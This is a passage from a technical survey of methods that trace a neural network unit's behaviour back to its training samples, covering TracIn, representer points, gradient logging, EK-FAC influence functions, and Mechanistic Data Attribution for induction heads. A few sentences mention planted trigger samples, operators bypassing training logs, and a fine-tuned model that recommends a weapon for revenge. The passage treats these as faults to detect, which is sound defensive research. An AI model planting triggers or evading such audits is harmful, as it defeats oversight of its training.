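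The score is positive when the two samples push the weights in similar directions. In the toy example, the steps are too large for the approximate scores to be accurate, and they add up to 0.313 instead of 0.219. With the smaller steps used to train an MNIST network, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the estimated and actual changes in loss at each step.

This still requires the weights at every step. When Garima and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the run consisted of 90 passes over 1.28 million images, or about 115 million uses of an image. Their practical version, TracInCP, evaluates the gradients only at a few saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints:

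$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla\ell(\theta_{t_i},z)\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_{t_i},z')$$

The derivation of TracInCP assumes that training visits each sample exactly once between checkpoints and keeps the learning rate constant in that interval. TracInCP assigns a score even to a sample that was never in the training set, so it is no longer a record of what happened during training. Garima and colleagues suggest reading a score as the effect the sample would have had if training had visited it at each checkpoint.

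The choice of checkpoints affects the result. In a CIFAR-10 network, a checkpoint from the 30th pass over the data exposed more of the mislabelled deer and frogs, while one from the 150th exposed more of the mislabelled trucks. Checkpoints saved after training has converged add little because the gradients are tiny by then.

### Restricting TracIn to one unit

A dot product of gradients is a sum over weights, so an analyst can compute it for some weights and ignore the rest. Garima and colleagues often used only the last fully connected layer to save computation. The same step can isolate a single unit $u$. Since the gradient for its weights is $\delta_u x_u$, the unit's part of the score is:

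$$\text{TracIn}_u(z,z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\delta_u(z)\,\delta_u(z')\,\big(x_u(z)\cdot x_u(z')\big)$$

with all quantities taken at checkpoint $i$. If $z'$ is the misread tiger with its correct label and $u$ is the stripe neuron, the most negative scores belong to training images whose changes to the stripe neuron made the error worse. Dropping $\delta_u(z')$ and reversing the sign turns this into a score for the neuron's weighted sum, which closely resembles the itemisation above. The constants again drop out of these formulas for simplicity.

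Adding the parts for all units gives the whole TracInCP score, so restricting the score to one unit introduces no further approximation. But the restricted score ignores a sample's effect on the earlier layers that feed the unit. Garima and colleagues tested whole layers and networks, so their results do not show how well the scores work for single units.

Their main test was finding wrong labels. They changed 10% of the CIFAR-10 training labels and ranked every sample by its TracInCP score on itself. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels. With influence functions or representer points (a method described below), the first 20% contained less than half.

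This is weak evidence that TracIn can trace an error back to its source. When $z$ and $z'$ are the same sample, the dot product is the squared length of its gradient, so the ranking only identifies samples that produce large gradients. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) compared a sample's score on itself, based on gradient dot products, with the length of its gradient. Both separated wrong labels from correct ones with an AUC of 0.795, where the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled sample ranks above a randomly chosen correctly labelled one.

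When Garima and colleagues listed influential samples for individual ImageNet and text predictions, they left out training samples that the model misclassified. Such samples have large gradients, so they get high positive or negative scores for many unrelated predictions. This filter is risky for finding faults, because it is likely to discard a mislabelled image that the network has not memorised.

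TracIn handles groups of similar samples better than leave-one-out does, as Garima and colleagues point out. It adds up each sample's updates separately, so each of the 300 or so mislabelled tigers gets its own share of the change to the unit, and the analyst can notice the group. The analyst still has to remove the whole group and retrain to find out whether it caused the error.

### Representer points

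Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, split a prediction by sample without any record of training. Their formula requires the training loss to include an L2 penalty on the last layer, which is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of that layer's squared weights. Training must also have reached a stationary point, where the gradient of loss plus penalty is zero. For one unit in the layer and $n$ training samples, that means:

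$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i x_i + 2\lambda w = 0$$

Solving for the weights gives:

$$w = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i x_i, \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{\delta_i}{2\lambda n}$$

The unit's weighted sum, or pre-activation, for a test sample with input $x$ is therefore $\sum_i \alpha_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$. Each term is the representer value of one training sample, which raises the pre-activation if the value is positive and lowers it if negative.

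The penalty is necessary because it pulls the weights towards zero, and at a stationary point the samples' gradients must balance that pull. Without the penalty, the gradients would sum to zero, and the equation would not determine $w$.

With the penalty, every gradient step also multiplies the old weights by $1-2\eta\lambda$, so earlier updates fade. If training stays close to its final weights for long enough, the starting weights and early updates disappear from the sum of updates, and only the representer formula remains. Representer values therefore show which samples hold a unit's weights in place at the end of training. If an image helped build a class neuron early on but the network now classifies it with near certainty, its $\delta_i$ is close to zero and it gets almost no credit.

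Many networks do not meet the two conditions. For these, Yeh and colleagues fit a new last layer, with the penalty, to reproduce the original network's outputs. On CIFAR-10 this took less than a minute, and the new outputs correlated almost perfectly with the old ones. Garima and colleagues object that the values then explain a different model and may not be faithful to the original. The new layer also makes faults harder to trace, because it learns from the original network's outputs. $\delta_i$ therefore measures the remaining gap between copy and original, and the calculation never uses the labels that the original network was trained on.

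Yeh and colleagues note that the same procedure works for any hidden layer with ReLU units. There, $\alpha_i$ is proportional to how far the copied unit's activation on sample $i$ falls below the original's. This can show which samples help reconstruct the unit's present behaviour, but not which ones produced it. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) counts it as a drawback that representer points use only the final layer's inputs, while influence functions use the whole model.

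A network trained to classify animals got 15 of 181 test photographs of antelopes wrong, classifying 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those that most strongly lowered the score for "antelope". Each of the four contained antelopes but was labelled as another animal in the picture, such as a zebra or an elephant. Yeh and colleagues conclude that the network learned from these images to lower the score for "antelope" when small antelopes appear with other large objects.

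This link from fault to output unit to data is plausible, but confirming it would require retraining without the four images. The explanation is also incomplete, because labels such as "zebra" and "elephant" do not explain why "deer" scored highest.

### Logging which text moved which weights

*Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* (2023) recorded the updates to hidden units during training. The researchers trained three-layer transformers with 12.2 million parameters on Wikipedia text, using plain gradient descent in batches of 20 passages. They first logged the change that each batch made, but found no relation between the changes and the text. They then computed each passage's gradient separately and stored its contribution to the change in each weight. The log took up 882 GB, even though it left out the large matrices that convert words to and from activations.

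They then kept only the largest changes in each step and looked for words that were unusually common in the passages that caused them. For one weight in the last layer, these words included "slam", "finals", "scoring" and "federer", so text about sport had apparently changed it. Weights with large changes often belonged to the same neuron, and the researchers pooled them. Finally, they switched each neuron off and checked whether the model's predictions of the listed words changed.

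Passages containing "war" had sharply changed the weights of neuron 96 in the last layer. The researchers looked at 232 places where the model predicted "war" with this neuron on, off or both, and switching it off changed the prediction in 56% of them. The neuron was not among the most or least active on "war", so a search by activation, like DeepFault's, would have missed what the researchers found with the log.

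The published examples also show that the name "war neuron" would be misleading. In all of them, the model predicted an unknown word while the neuron was on and "war" once it was off, so the neuron had been suppressing "war". The log showed a word that the neuron affects, but not whether the neuron makes that word more or less likely.

Switching off the same neuron also changed the prediction in all seven cases involving "kakapo", which was not among the words identified from the log. Other words, such as "song", "film" and "episode", appeared on the lists for more than one neuron, perhaps because they are common in the training text. The link between a neuron and its listed passages is therefore loose, and the experiments did not include retraining without those passages.

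The procedure selected 46 neurons, and the researchers judged that 23 of them, all in the last layer, had some connection with the listed words. The method failed for earlier layers and for attention heads, which work with relations between words rather than single words. It would probably also miss concepts in superposition, because it searches for unusually large weight changes, and learning a concept that is spread evenly over many neurons changes each weight only slightly.

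### What batches, momentum and Adam do to the record

Batches cause the least trouble, because each of $b$ samples contributes $1/b$ of its own gradient to the change in the weights. The drop in test loss cannot be divided exactly in this way, so TracIn uses a first-order approximation. Two common techniques make even the change in the weights harder to divide among the samples. Gradient clipping, which the language model experiments used, shrinks the whole batch's gradient if its norm exceeds a threshold, so a sample's contribution depends on the rest of the batch. Batch normalisation rescales activations using averages over the batch, so each sample's gradient depends directly on the other samples.

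Momentum spreads a sample's effect over many steps. In one common form, with $g_t$ as the batch gradient:

$$v_t = \beta v_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta v_t$$

*Nested Learning* (2025) describes momentum as learning on two levels, where an inner memory stores gradients and the weights then change by the memory's value. With $\beta = 0.9$, a gradient moves the weights by $\eta g_t$ in its own step, by $0.9\,\eta g_t$ in the next, and by almost $10\,\eta g_t$ in total. If successive gradients are similar, nine tenths of the movement in any one step comes from earlier batches, so attributing it all to the current batch would mostly credit the wrong samples. Because the effects add up, the movement can still be divided exactly among the samples, but this requires tracking every gradient through the later steps.

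Adam, a widely used optimiser, is more difficult. It divides a running average of each weight's gradients, $\hat m_t$, by the square root of a running average of their squares, $\hat v_t$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If Adam used only the current gradient for both averages, a gradient of 0.01 and a gradient of 10 would move the weight almost equally far. But the averages also include earlier gradients, so a sample with a large gradient enlarges the denominator and shrinks the movements caused by later samples. If an analyst treats the recorded denominators as fixed, the contributions add up correctly, but the record leaves out the samples' effects on the denominators. This is another way the record differs from a counterfactual.

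Garima and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation of TracIn changes under Adam, but they expect TracInCP to keep its form. They applied it to a network they had trained with Adam to predict house prices.

### Logging systems from 2026

For big models, a complete log is too large to store. *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* estimates that one for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, would need about 490 billion gigabytes. Nautiyal's Traceprop shrinks the log by compressing each sample's gradient as training computes it. In a linear layer, it multiplies the two factors of the gradient, the inputs and the error signals, by small random matrices and stores the product of the results. The dot product of two compressed gradients is an unbiased estimate of the originals' dot product. Traceprop also collects statistics on the curvature of the loss in the same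 pass.

Traceprop's logging added 2.6% to the time taken to fine-tune a language model with one billion parameters, and 11.3% for a model with 6.9 billion. The best configuration of LogIX, a rival tool, added 10.7% and 27.0% respectively. Traceprop's figures are low partly because it logs only the small matrices that LoRA, a fine-tuning method, adds to a model. The original weights stay fixed, and the log contains nothing about the much longer training that produced them.

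Nautiyal checked the scores by retraining on random subsets of the data, but only for a small transformer. The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes was 0.64 with the curvature statistics and 0.59 without them, about the same as for LogIX. For a fine-tuned model with 160 million parameters, no method did better than noise. Nautiyal suggests this is because a pretrained model depends too little on any single fine-tuning sample. In a test with planted triggers, comparing the network's hidden activations for different samples worked better than every gradient score.

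The random matrices used for compression mix a layer's units together, and in the main experiments they reduced each side of the gradient to eight numbers. The resulting log is suitable for comparing samples, but an analyst can't read a single neuron's share from it.

*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) introduces FG-Trac, which keeps a record of training that anyone can check for later changes. It logs when each sample entered training and how the pipeline used it, together with TracInCP scores at selected checkpoints, and stores a cryptographic fingerprint of the log on a blockchain. For a small CIFAR-10 network, logging added less than 2% to the time per pass over the data and produced 1.2 GB of records in 100 passes. For two models that diagnosed disorders from brain scans, logging made each pass take 2.5 and 2.9 times as long.

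The fingerprint protects the log but does not make its scores correct. FG-Trac's formula leaves out the learning rate, and the brain-scan models were trained with Adam, so the stored scores are not the actual updates. The scores also cover the whole model rather than individual units. The system does not protect against an operator who bypasses the logging before the fingerprint exists.

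## Influence functions aimed at a single unit

An influence function estimates how a different training set would have changed the network, without needing a record of the training run. It starts from the trained weights and calculates how they would shift if one sample counted slightly more. The effect of that shift on a single unit indicates whether the sample strengthens or weakens the unit.

### Reweighting one sample

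Let $R(\theta)$ be the average loss over the $n$ training samples, and assume that training has found the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise it. Giving sample $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ changes the objective, and the best weights change with it:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta\;\big[R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)\big]$$

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every small $\epsilon$:

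$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\epsilon$ and then setting $\epsilon=0$ gives:

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$. For any differentiable quantity $f$, the chain rule turns the shift in the weights into an influence score:

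$$\mathcal I(z,f)=-\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

A positive score means more weight on $z$ raises $f$. Removing $z$ lowers its weight by $1/n$, which changes $f$ by about $-\mathcal I(z,f)/n$.

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) uses the loss on a test sample as $f$. A positive score then means that the training sample is harmful, because it raises that loss. (TracIn scores have the opposite sign, since they measure how much the loss falls.) If $f$ is a unit's activation, a positive score means that the training sample makes the unit more active.

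A minimal example has one weight $w$, an input that is always 1, and three training samples with targets 1, 1 and 4. The activation equals $w$. With the loss $\tfrac12(w-\text{target})^2$, training ends at $w=2$, the average of the targets, and the Hessian is 1.

| Sample | Target | Gradient at $w=2$ | Influence score | Estimated change if removed | Exact change if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
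| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | +0.33 | +0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | +0.33 | +0.50 |
| 3 | 4 | −2 | +2 | −0.67 | −1.00 |

The third sample has the largest score, and the sign is right. But the formula gives a fall in $w$ of 0.67, while retraining on the two remaining samples gives $w=1$, a fall of 1. The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of all three samples, although removing one sample removes a third of it.

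In this model, the exact effect of removing one sample is $n/(n-1)$ times the estimate, so with 1,000 samples the error would be only 0.1%. The error is larger when the analyst removes a large group. If some 300 of about 1,300 "tiger cat" images are really tigers, removing them all would have about 1.3 times the estimated effect, even in this simple model.

The three scores add up to zero. This is true at any exact minimum, because the samples' gradients cancel there.

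### What the inverse Hessian does

Without the inverse Hessian, the score would be a dot product of gradients, much as in TracIn. The inverse Hessian accounts for how much a change in the network's weights would raise the loss on the rest of the training data. If the loss curves steeply in some direction, moving the weights that way would raise it on many other samples, so one sample can shift them only a little. For a gradient of 1, each unit of extra weight on the sample shifts the network's weights by 0.1 if the curvature is 10, and by 10 if the curvature is 0.1.

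Koh and Liang showed why the Hessian matters with a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, because pixel values are never negative and so any two images have a non-negative dot product. With the full formula, they found that many of the 7s were harmful. One looked so different from the test image that it lowered the model's probability for the correct answer.

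Deep networks break the assumptions behind the derivation. Training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, and many different weights may fit the data equally well. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces $H$ with $G+\lambda I$. $G$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as linear in the weights near their current values and never has negative curvature. Damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, guarantees an inverse.

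With this substitution, the score now approximates how the weights would respond to the extra sample if a penalty kept them close to their present values and the network close to its present outputs. That response can differ a good deal from the effect of retraining the network.

### EK-FAC

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its curvature matrix has a trillion entries. Grosse and colleagues made the inversion computationally feasible with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

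The first simplification is to ignore interactions between layers. Each layer then has its own curvature matrix.

The second uses the structure of the gradient. For one input, the gradient for a layer's weights consists of every product of an input activation $a_i$ and an error signal $\delta_j$. EK-FAC starts by assuming that activations and error signals are independent of each other. The curvature then factors into two much smaller matrices:

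$$G \approx A\otimes S,\qquad A=\mathbb E[aa^\top],\quad S=\mathbb E[\delta\delta^\top]$$

$A$ records how the layer's inputs vary together, and $S$ records how its error signals vary together. The Kronecker product, $\otimes$, multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. In the example, each matrix has a million entries, and a computer can invert the two separately. Grosse and colleagues compute the error signals with labels drawn from the model's predictions rather than from the training data, because this makes the average match the Gauss-Newton Hessian.

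The third step corrects for the independence assumption. The eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$ are perpendicular directions along which the components of the inputs and of the error signals, respectively, are uncorrelated. For each pair of an input direction and an error-signal direction, the factored form estimates the curvature as the average squared input times the average squared error signal. This estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose that the squared input along one direction is 10 on a tenth of the samples and 0 on the rest, and that the squared error signal has the same values on the same samples. Both averages are 1, so the factored form gives a curvature of 1, but the average of the products is 10. EK-FAC keeps the directions and measures the average product from actual gradients.

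To apply the inverse, the computer expresses the gradient of the target $f$ in terms of the paired directions, divides each component by its measured curvature plus $\lambda$, and converts the result back. It needs to do this only once for each target. Each training sample's score is then a single dot product, though the analyst still has to compute a gradient for each sample.

For a single neuron, the factored form shows what the curvature adds to the bookkeeping methods. $S$ shrinks to one number $c$, the average squared error signal. If $f$ is the neuron's weighted sum for a new input $x'$, then:

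$$\mathcal I(z,f)\approx-\,\delta(z)\;x'^\top(cA+\lambda I)^{-1}x(z)$$

As in the itemised sum of updates, a sample matters if it has a large error signal and its input to the neuron resembles the new input. But the inverse gives less weight to similarity along directions that most inputs share. If most photographs have a bright background, for example, two of them would no longer count as similar just because they both have one.

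EK-FAC is fast, but a high score is far from proof of influence. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library for data attribution, reports a rank correlation of only 0.257 between EK-FAC scores and the results of retraining for a fine-tuned GPT-2, compared with 0.983 for a method that differentiates through the whole training run.

### Mechanistic Data Attribution

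Because EK-FAC treats layers separately, Grosse and colleagues could split each influence score by layer. In language models with up to 52 billion parameters, they found that influence was, on average, spread about evenly across the layers. The split shows how much of a training sample's effect on the model's output comes through each layer's weights, but it doesn't measure the sample's effect on a single unit.

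Chen and colleagues narrow both the weights and the target to a single unit in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, in four steps:

1. They locate a unit with a monitoring score and find the training steps during which it forms.
2. They restrict the gradients and the curvature to the unit's own weights, $\theta_{\text{sub}}$.
3. They replace the test loss with a probe function, which measures how well the unit does its job.
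4. They score the training samples from those steps and rank them.

The score is the ordinary influence function with these substitutions:

$$\mathcal I_{\text{MDA}}(z)=-\nabla_{\theta_{\text{sub}}}f_{\text{probe}}^{\;\top}\;\hat H_{\text{sub}}^{-1}\;\nabla_{\theta_{\text{sub}}}L(z)$$

where $\hat H_{\text{sub}}$ is the EK-FAC estimate for the unit's weights. $L(z)$ is still the model's usual loss on the training text. A positive score means that more weight on $z$ should improve the unit's performance.

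Restricting the curvature amounts to freezing all the other weights, which can change the result considerably. Suppose two weights have nearly the same effect, so that their Hessian has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it, and a sample has a gradient of 1 for the first weight only. With the second weight frozen, the first shifts by 1 for each unit of extra sample weight. If both can move, the first shifts by 5.3 and the second by 4.7 in the opposite direction. The second shift offsets most of the increase in loss that the first would cause on other samples.

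The probe and the weights depend on the kind of unit:

| Unit | Monitoring score | Probe function | Weights included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | Attention to the token that should be copied | How much the head's output raises the score of that token | Query, key, value and output matrices |
| Previous-token head | Attention to the token just before | The same, on random text | Query and key matrices |
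| Neuron | Activation on text that should trigger it | Activation on such text | Incoming and outgoing weights |
| SAE feature | Activation on text that should trigger it | Activation, or quality of reconstruction | The feature's encoder and decoder weights |

Chen and colleagues treat a head's query and key matrices as one block because the attention weights depend on the product of queries and keys, so changing one matrix alters the effect of the other. They treat the value and output matrices as separate blocks and add up the three scores. The approximation is useful even for a small head. In their smallest model, one head's query and key matrices together have 8,192 weights, so the full curvature matrix would have 67 million entries, while the approximation's two factors have about 20,000 entries in total.

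Some of the choices in the table are less convincing. A neuron's activation does not depend on its outgoing weights, so when the activation is the probe, those weights add nothing to the score unless the curvature estimate links them to the incoming weights. The language model's loss depends on an SAE feature's weights only if the analyst inserts the autoencoder into the model. Even then, the score would describe how those weights respond, not how the language model came to represent the concept.

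### Induction heads

The main experiments concern induction heads, which copy from earlier text. If a news report introduces "Ada Quill" and later mentions "Ada" again, the head attends from the second "Ada" to "Quill", the token after the first "Ada". *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) also uses this attention pattern as its working definition of an induction head, following Olsson and colleagues (2022).

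An induction head typically relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. That head attends from each position to the one before it, so at "Quill" it records that the preceding token was "Ada". The induction head can then attend to a position with this record. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that both kinds of head are over-represented in the set of components that Pythia models use to copy across different kinds of input. (Pythia is a family of language models with public training data.) In the one-billion-parameter model, every head the study labelled an induction head belonged to this shared set.

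To find induction heads, Chen and colleagues generate 8 to 20 random tokens and repeat the sequence once. They then measure how much attention each position in the second copy gives to the token that followed its match in the first copy. Random tokens prevent the model from relying on familiar phrases.

A head's attention pattern does not prove that the head performs the corresponding function. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) examined heads in one model that would later attend to the first token of a text. After 1,000 training steps they barely did so, but switching them off already lowered accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations relative to matched controls. In a Pythia model, by contrast, an attention pattern appeared before the heads had any measurable function.

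For induction heads, Chen and colleagues use a probe that includes the head's output. It adds up how much the head directly raises the logit of the token to copy. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. Samples selected with a simpler probe that measured only attention had a weaker effect in retraining. The researchers also switched off the main head in their smallest model and recorded how far the correct token's logit fell. This fall followed the same course during training as the attention score, so the score was a reasonable guide to the head's function in this case.

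### The retraining tests

Grosse and colleagues expected influence functions to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits, because the estimate describes small changes around the trained weights. Chen and colleagues nevertheless apply the method to this kind of event, scoring samples at checkpoints from the period when a head is forming. The weights are not at a minimum then, so the derivation does not strictly hold, and their case depends on the results of retraining the models with different data.

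The researchers trained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters from scratch and saved checkpoints at short intervals. In the 14M model, the main induction head formed between steps 1,000 and 2,000. They scored all 1,024,000 samples the model saw in that period and selected the 100,000 with the highest scores. In some runs, they inserted extra copies of these samples at step 900. In others, they masked the samples, so the model still processed them but their gradients did not contribute to the weight updates. The random seeds, data order and settings followed the original Pythia run, and control runs repeated or masked the same number of random samples.

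In all four models, repeating the top samples made the induction heads form faster than repeating random ones did. Masking the top samples had the opposite effect. Previous-token heads responded the same way. In the 70M and 160M models, repetition also caused an early drop in the induction score, which the researchers regard as a sign of faster formation. The 14M model's score fluctuates after its peak even in ordinary training.

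These results are better evidence than most in this field because they include both interventions and random controls. They show that the ranking contains causal information about groups of samples, but they do not validate the score of any single sample because every test moved a large group at once.

### What the top samples had in common

The highest-scoring samples were full of repetition. They included XML files with long strings that recurred almost unchanged, LaTeX mathematics, code, database rows, and junk text that repeated one short string. This makes sense because an induction head lowers the loss most on repetitive text.

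Chen and colleagues tested whether a search for repetitive text could have found equally useful samples without the influence calculation. They inserted text with the same repeated two- and three-token phrases as the top-ranked samples, matched for subject area and for entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The matched text had less effect than the top-ranked samples, so the influence ranking captures something beyond the repetition of short phrases.

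Influence was concentrated but not confined to a few samples. The top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence, and high-scoring samples appeared at a steady rate throughout the period. Positive scores outweighed negative ones overall. Chen and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why the heads emerge, but it comes close to restating that they were emerging. The scores would cancel at a minimum of the training loss, as they do in the three-target example, so a positive total mainly shows that an average training step was still strengthening the head.

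Samples that scored highly for one induction head tended to score highly for others. The researchers compared the top samples of three induction heads and three other heads in the 14M model. They found a large overlap among the induction heads but much less between those and the other heads. When they took the top 100,000 samples for one induction head and scored them for every other head, the scores were about ten times as high for induction heads as for most of the rest. Repeating or masking one head's top samples also changed the other induction heads.

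The method can distinguish the data responsible for copying from samples that simply have large gradients, but it does not identify data that affects only one head. If an analyst traced a faulty head and deleted its most influential samples, every head with a similar function would probably change too.

### From samples to synthetic text

Chen and colleagues also based new training data on the top samples. They gave the 2,000 highest-scoring samples from the 14M model to DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, which extracted about 900 structural patterns and wrote a program for each one to generate new text. The researchers inserted between 10,000 and 100,000 of these synthetic samples into the training of each model and measured the induction score at the end of the period.

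| Model | Gain from synthetic text | Score with synthetic text | Score after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 12.3% | 0.485 | 0.432 |
| 31M | 10.8% | 0.523 | 0.472 |
| 70M | 15.8% | 0.352 | 0.304 |
| 160M | 9.8% | 0.558 | 0.508 |
| 160M, with patterns from its own top samples | 2.6% | 0.521 | 0.508 |

Patterns from the smallest model worked better in the 160M model than its own patterns did. An analyst could therefore reduce the computation needed by tracing a small model and applying the findings to a larger one. However, the scores have no margins of error, so the comparison needs repeating.

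In the 14M model, synthetic samples did better than the original top samples in insertions of up to 50,000, but the originals did better at 100,000, perhaps because the synthetic ones became too repetitive. Inserting synthetic text did not noticeably harm general language modelling or recall of facts.

The synthetic text strengthened the induction heads even though it contained none of the original documents. Induction heads apparently depend on a kind of structure that many documents share. An analyst who wants to remove a unit by removing its data may therefore find that no small set of samples is responsible.

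### Why masking delays a head but does not prevent it

The top samples were necessary only for the heads to form as early as they did, since the heads eventually became about as strong without them. Chen and colleagues make the stronger claim that the samples were necessary for the heads to develop.

Two further experiments in the 14M model support the same conclusion. The researchers replaced the top samples in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with top samples from earlier or later in training. All the replacements worked better than random ones, so a sample's original position in training made little difference. They also masked a random 95% of the samples in these steps, and the induction score still rose. About 51 of the 1,024 samples in each step remained, and on average a random selection pushes the weights in the same direction as the full batch.

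The researchers conclude that induction heads develop as evidence steadily accumulates from ordinary text, and that the top samples each supply more of it. A fault may behave differently. If an attacker planted a trigger in 200 samples, no other text supports the unit that responds to it, and masking those samples might prevent the unit from forming. Masking the top 10% might only delay a fault that comes from a pattern throughout the dataset, such as a common labelling error.

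The experiments also addressed the long-standing idea that induction heads are a basis of in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. Chen and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token minus the average loss on the first 50, so a lower number means better use of context. In-context learning improved when repeated samples strengthened the induction heads and got worse when masking weakened them.

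They call this causal evidence for the link but acknowledge that there could be hidden common causes. This objection is serious because the intervention changed the training data, not just the head. Repetitive text could improve in-context learning by training other parts of the model, and the top samples did affect more than one head. Other researchers have switched off the heads in a trained model, which isolates their role better.

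### Roles that move, and effects that go missing

Interpreting an influence score for a unit requires assuming that the unit will keep its role. This was broadly true in the 14M model, where the interventions changed the heads' induction scores by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction. In the 160M model, one head's score fell by 0.26 while other heads became stronger, as though they had taken over its role. A sample might therefore weaken the head under study while helping the model to copy, and an analyst who measured only that head would wrongly conclude that the sample impaired copying.

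Like TracIn restricted to one unit, the score leaves out indirect effects. A sample that strengthens a previous-token head may help the induction head that depends on it, but the sample's score for the induction head does not include this effect. Adding up scores along the whole path would include it, but Chen and colleagues decided against this because the total would not show whether a sample had shaped the induction head or only the head that feeds it. When tracing a fault, leaving out indirect effects could hide the cause altogether.

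Evidence for other kinds of unit is limited. Chen and colleagues specify a probe for neurons but report no experiments on neurons. In their examples from the 70M model, the top samples for one SAE feature contained LaTeX mathematical notation, and those for another contained many line breaks. The samples fit the features, but a simple search for text that activates each feature might have found the same ones, and Chen and colleagues did not retrain the model without them. Concept Influence and Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution develop the approach further for learned directions and features.

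### Cost

Tracing a head took 11.6 hours on one A100 graphics processor for the 14M model and 47.3 hours for the 160M model. Chen and colleagues also scored samples for two larger models from the OLMo-2 family, which took 80 hours for the one with a billion parameters and 384 hours for the one with seven billion. The main text of *Mechanistic Data Attribution* describes the growth in computing time with model size as sub-linear, while an appendix calls it approximately linear. Sub-linear fits the figures better over the whole range, since the largest model has 500 times as many parameters as the smallest and took about 33 times as long.

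For the seven-billion-parameter model, the analysis takes two days on a machine with eight processors. The top samples for this model showed a looser kind of repetition, such as tables of monthly values and lists built from one template. But the researchers thought retraining at this scale would take too much computation, so they did not confirm that these samples shaped the heads. The two days also cover only a limited period of training, and the analyst must have checkpoints from that period. If developers release only the final weights, no one else can run the analysis.

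A real investigation may implicate dozens of units. Grosse and colleagues faced a similar problem with many outputs. Computing the gradient of each training sample took the most compute, so they reused each gradient across outputs. They also compressed the vector for each output so that hundreds fitted in memory at once. The same approach could in principle work for many units, and the library by Quirke and colleagues can already store gradients separately for each attention head.

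### Normal heads and faulty ones

Every unit in the retraining tests was working properly. Induction and previous-token heads appear reliably in language models, researchers know what they do, and a probe for their function is easy to write. None of this is true of a faulty unit. Its probe would have to measure the unit's contribution to the error rather than how well it does its job.

In the example of the misread tiger, a suitable probe for the stripe neuron $u$ would be its contribution to the wrong class minus its contribution to the right one:

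$$f=a_u\,(w_{u\to\text{tiger cat}}-w_{u\to\text{tiger}})$$

averaged over tigers that the network misreads. Unlike the plain activation, this quantity depends on the outgoing weights. The analyst could therefore compute one score for the neuron's incoming weights and another for the two outgoing ones. High scores for the incoming weights would point to images that made the detector respond more strongly to these tigers. High scores for the outgoing weights would point to images that tied stripes to "tiger cat", among them the mislabelled tigers.

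Correctly labelled cats with striped coats would also score positively on the outgoing weights, because the network learns the same connection from them. Their scores would be small if the network already classified them confidently, but not if it had difficulty classifying them. The ranking would therefore mix mislabelled images with correctly labelled ones, and someone would have to inspect the images and retrain without the mislabelled ones to confirm the cause. Chen and colleagues did not test this kind of target.

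## Attribution to learned directions and features

Some faults are not confined to a single neuron or attention head. If fine-tuning makes a language model more flattering or more malicious, the change may be spread over thousands of neurons, each of which also does other work. An analyst can instead choose a direction in a layer's activation space that represents flattery or malice, and ask which training samples moved the model's activations along it.

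A direction is a list of numbers $v$, one for each neuron in the layer. If $a(x)$ is the list of the layer's activations for an input $x$, the activation of the direction is the dot product:

$$f_v(x) = v\cdot a(x)$$

A neuron is the special case where $v$ is 1 in one coordinate and 0 in the others. Since $f_v$ is differentiable, it can serve as a probe function in the influence formula, just as a neuron's activation can.

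The usual alternative is to trace the loss on one particular answer. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this favours training texts that resemble the answer on the surface. In one example, a fine-tuned model recommended a weapon to a user who wanted revenge, and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech laws. Influence functions computed for this answer gave the highest scores to groups of training texts about legal terms, tax relief and food. When the calculation used a direction for "evil" instead, the top groups were about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

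### Choosing a direction

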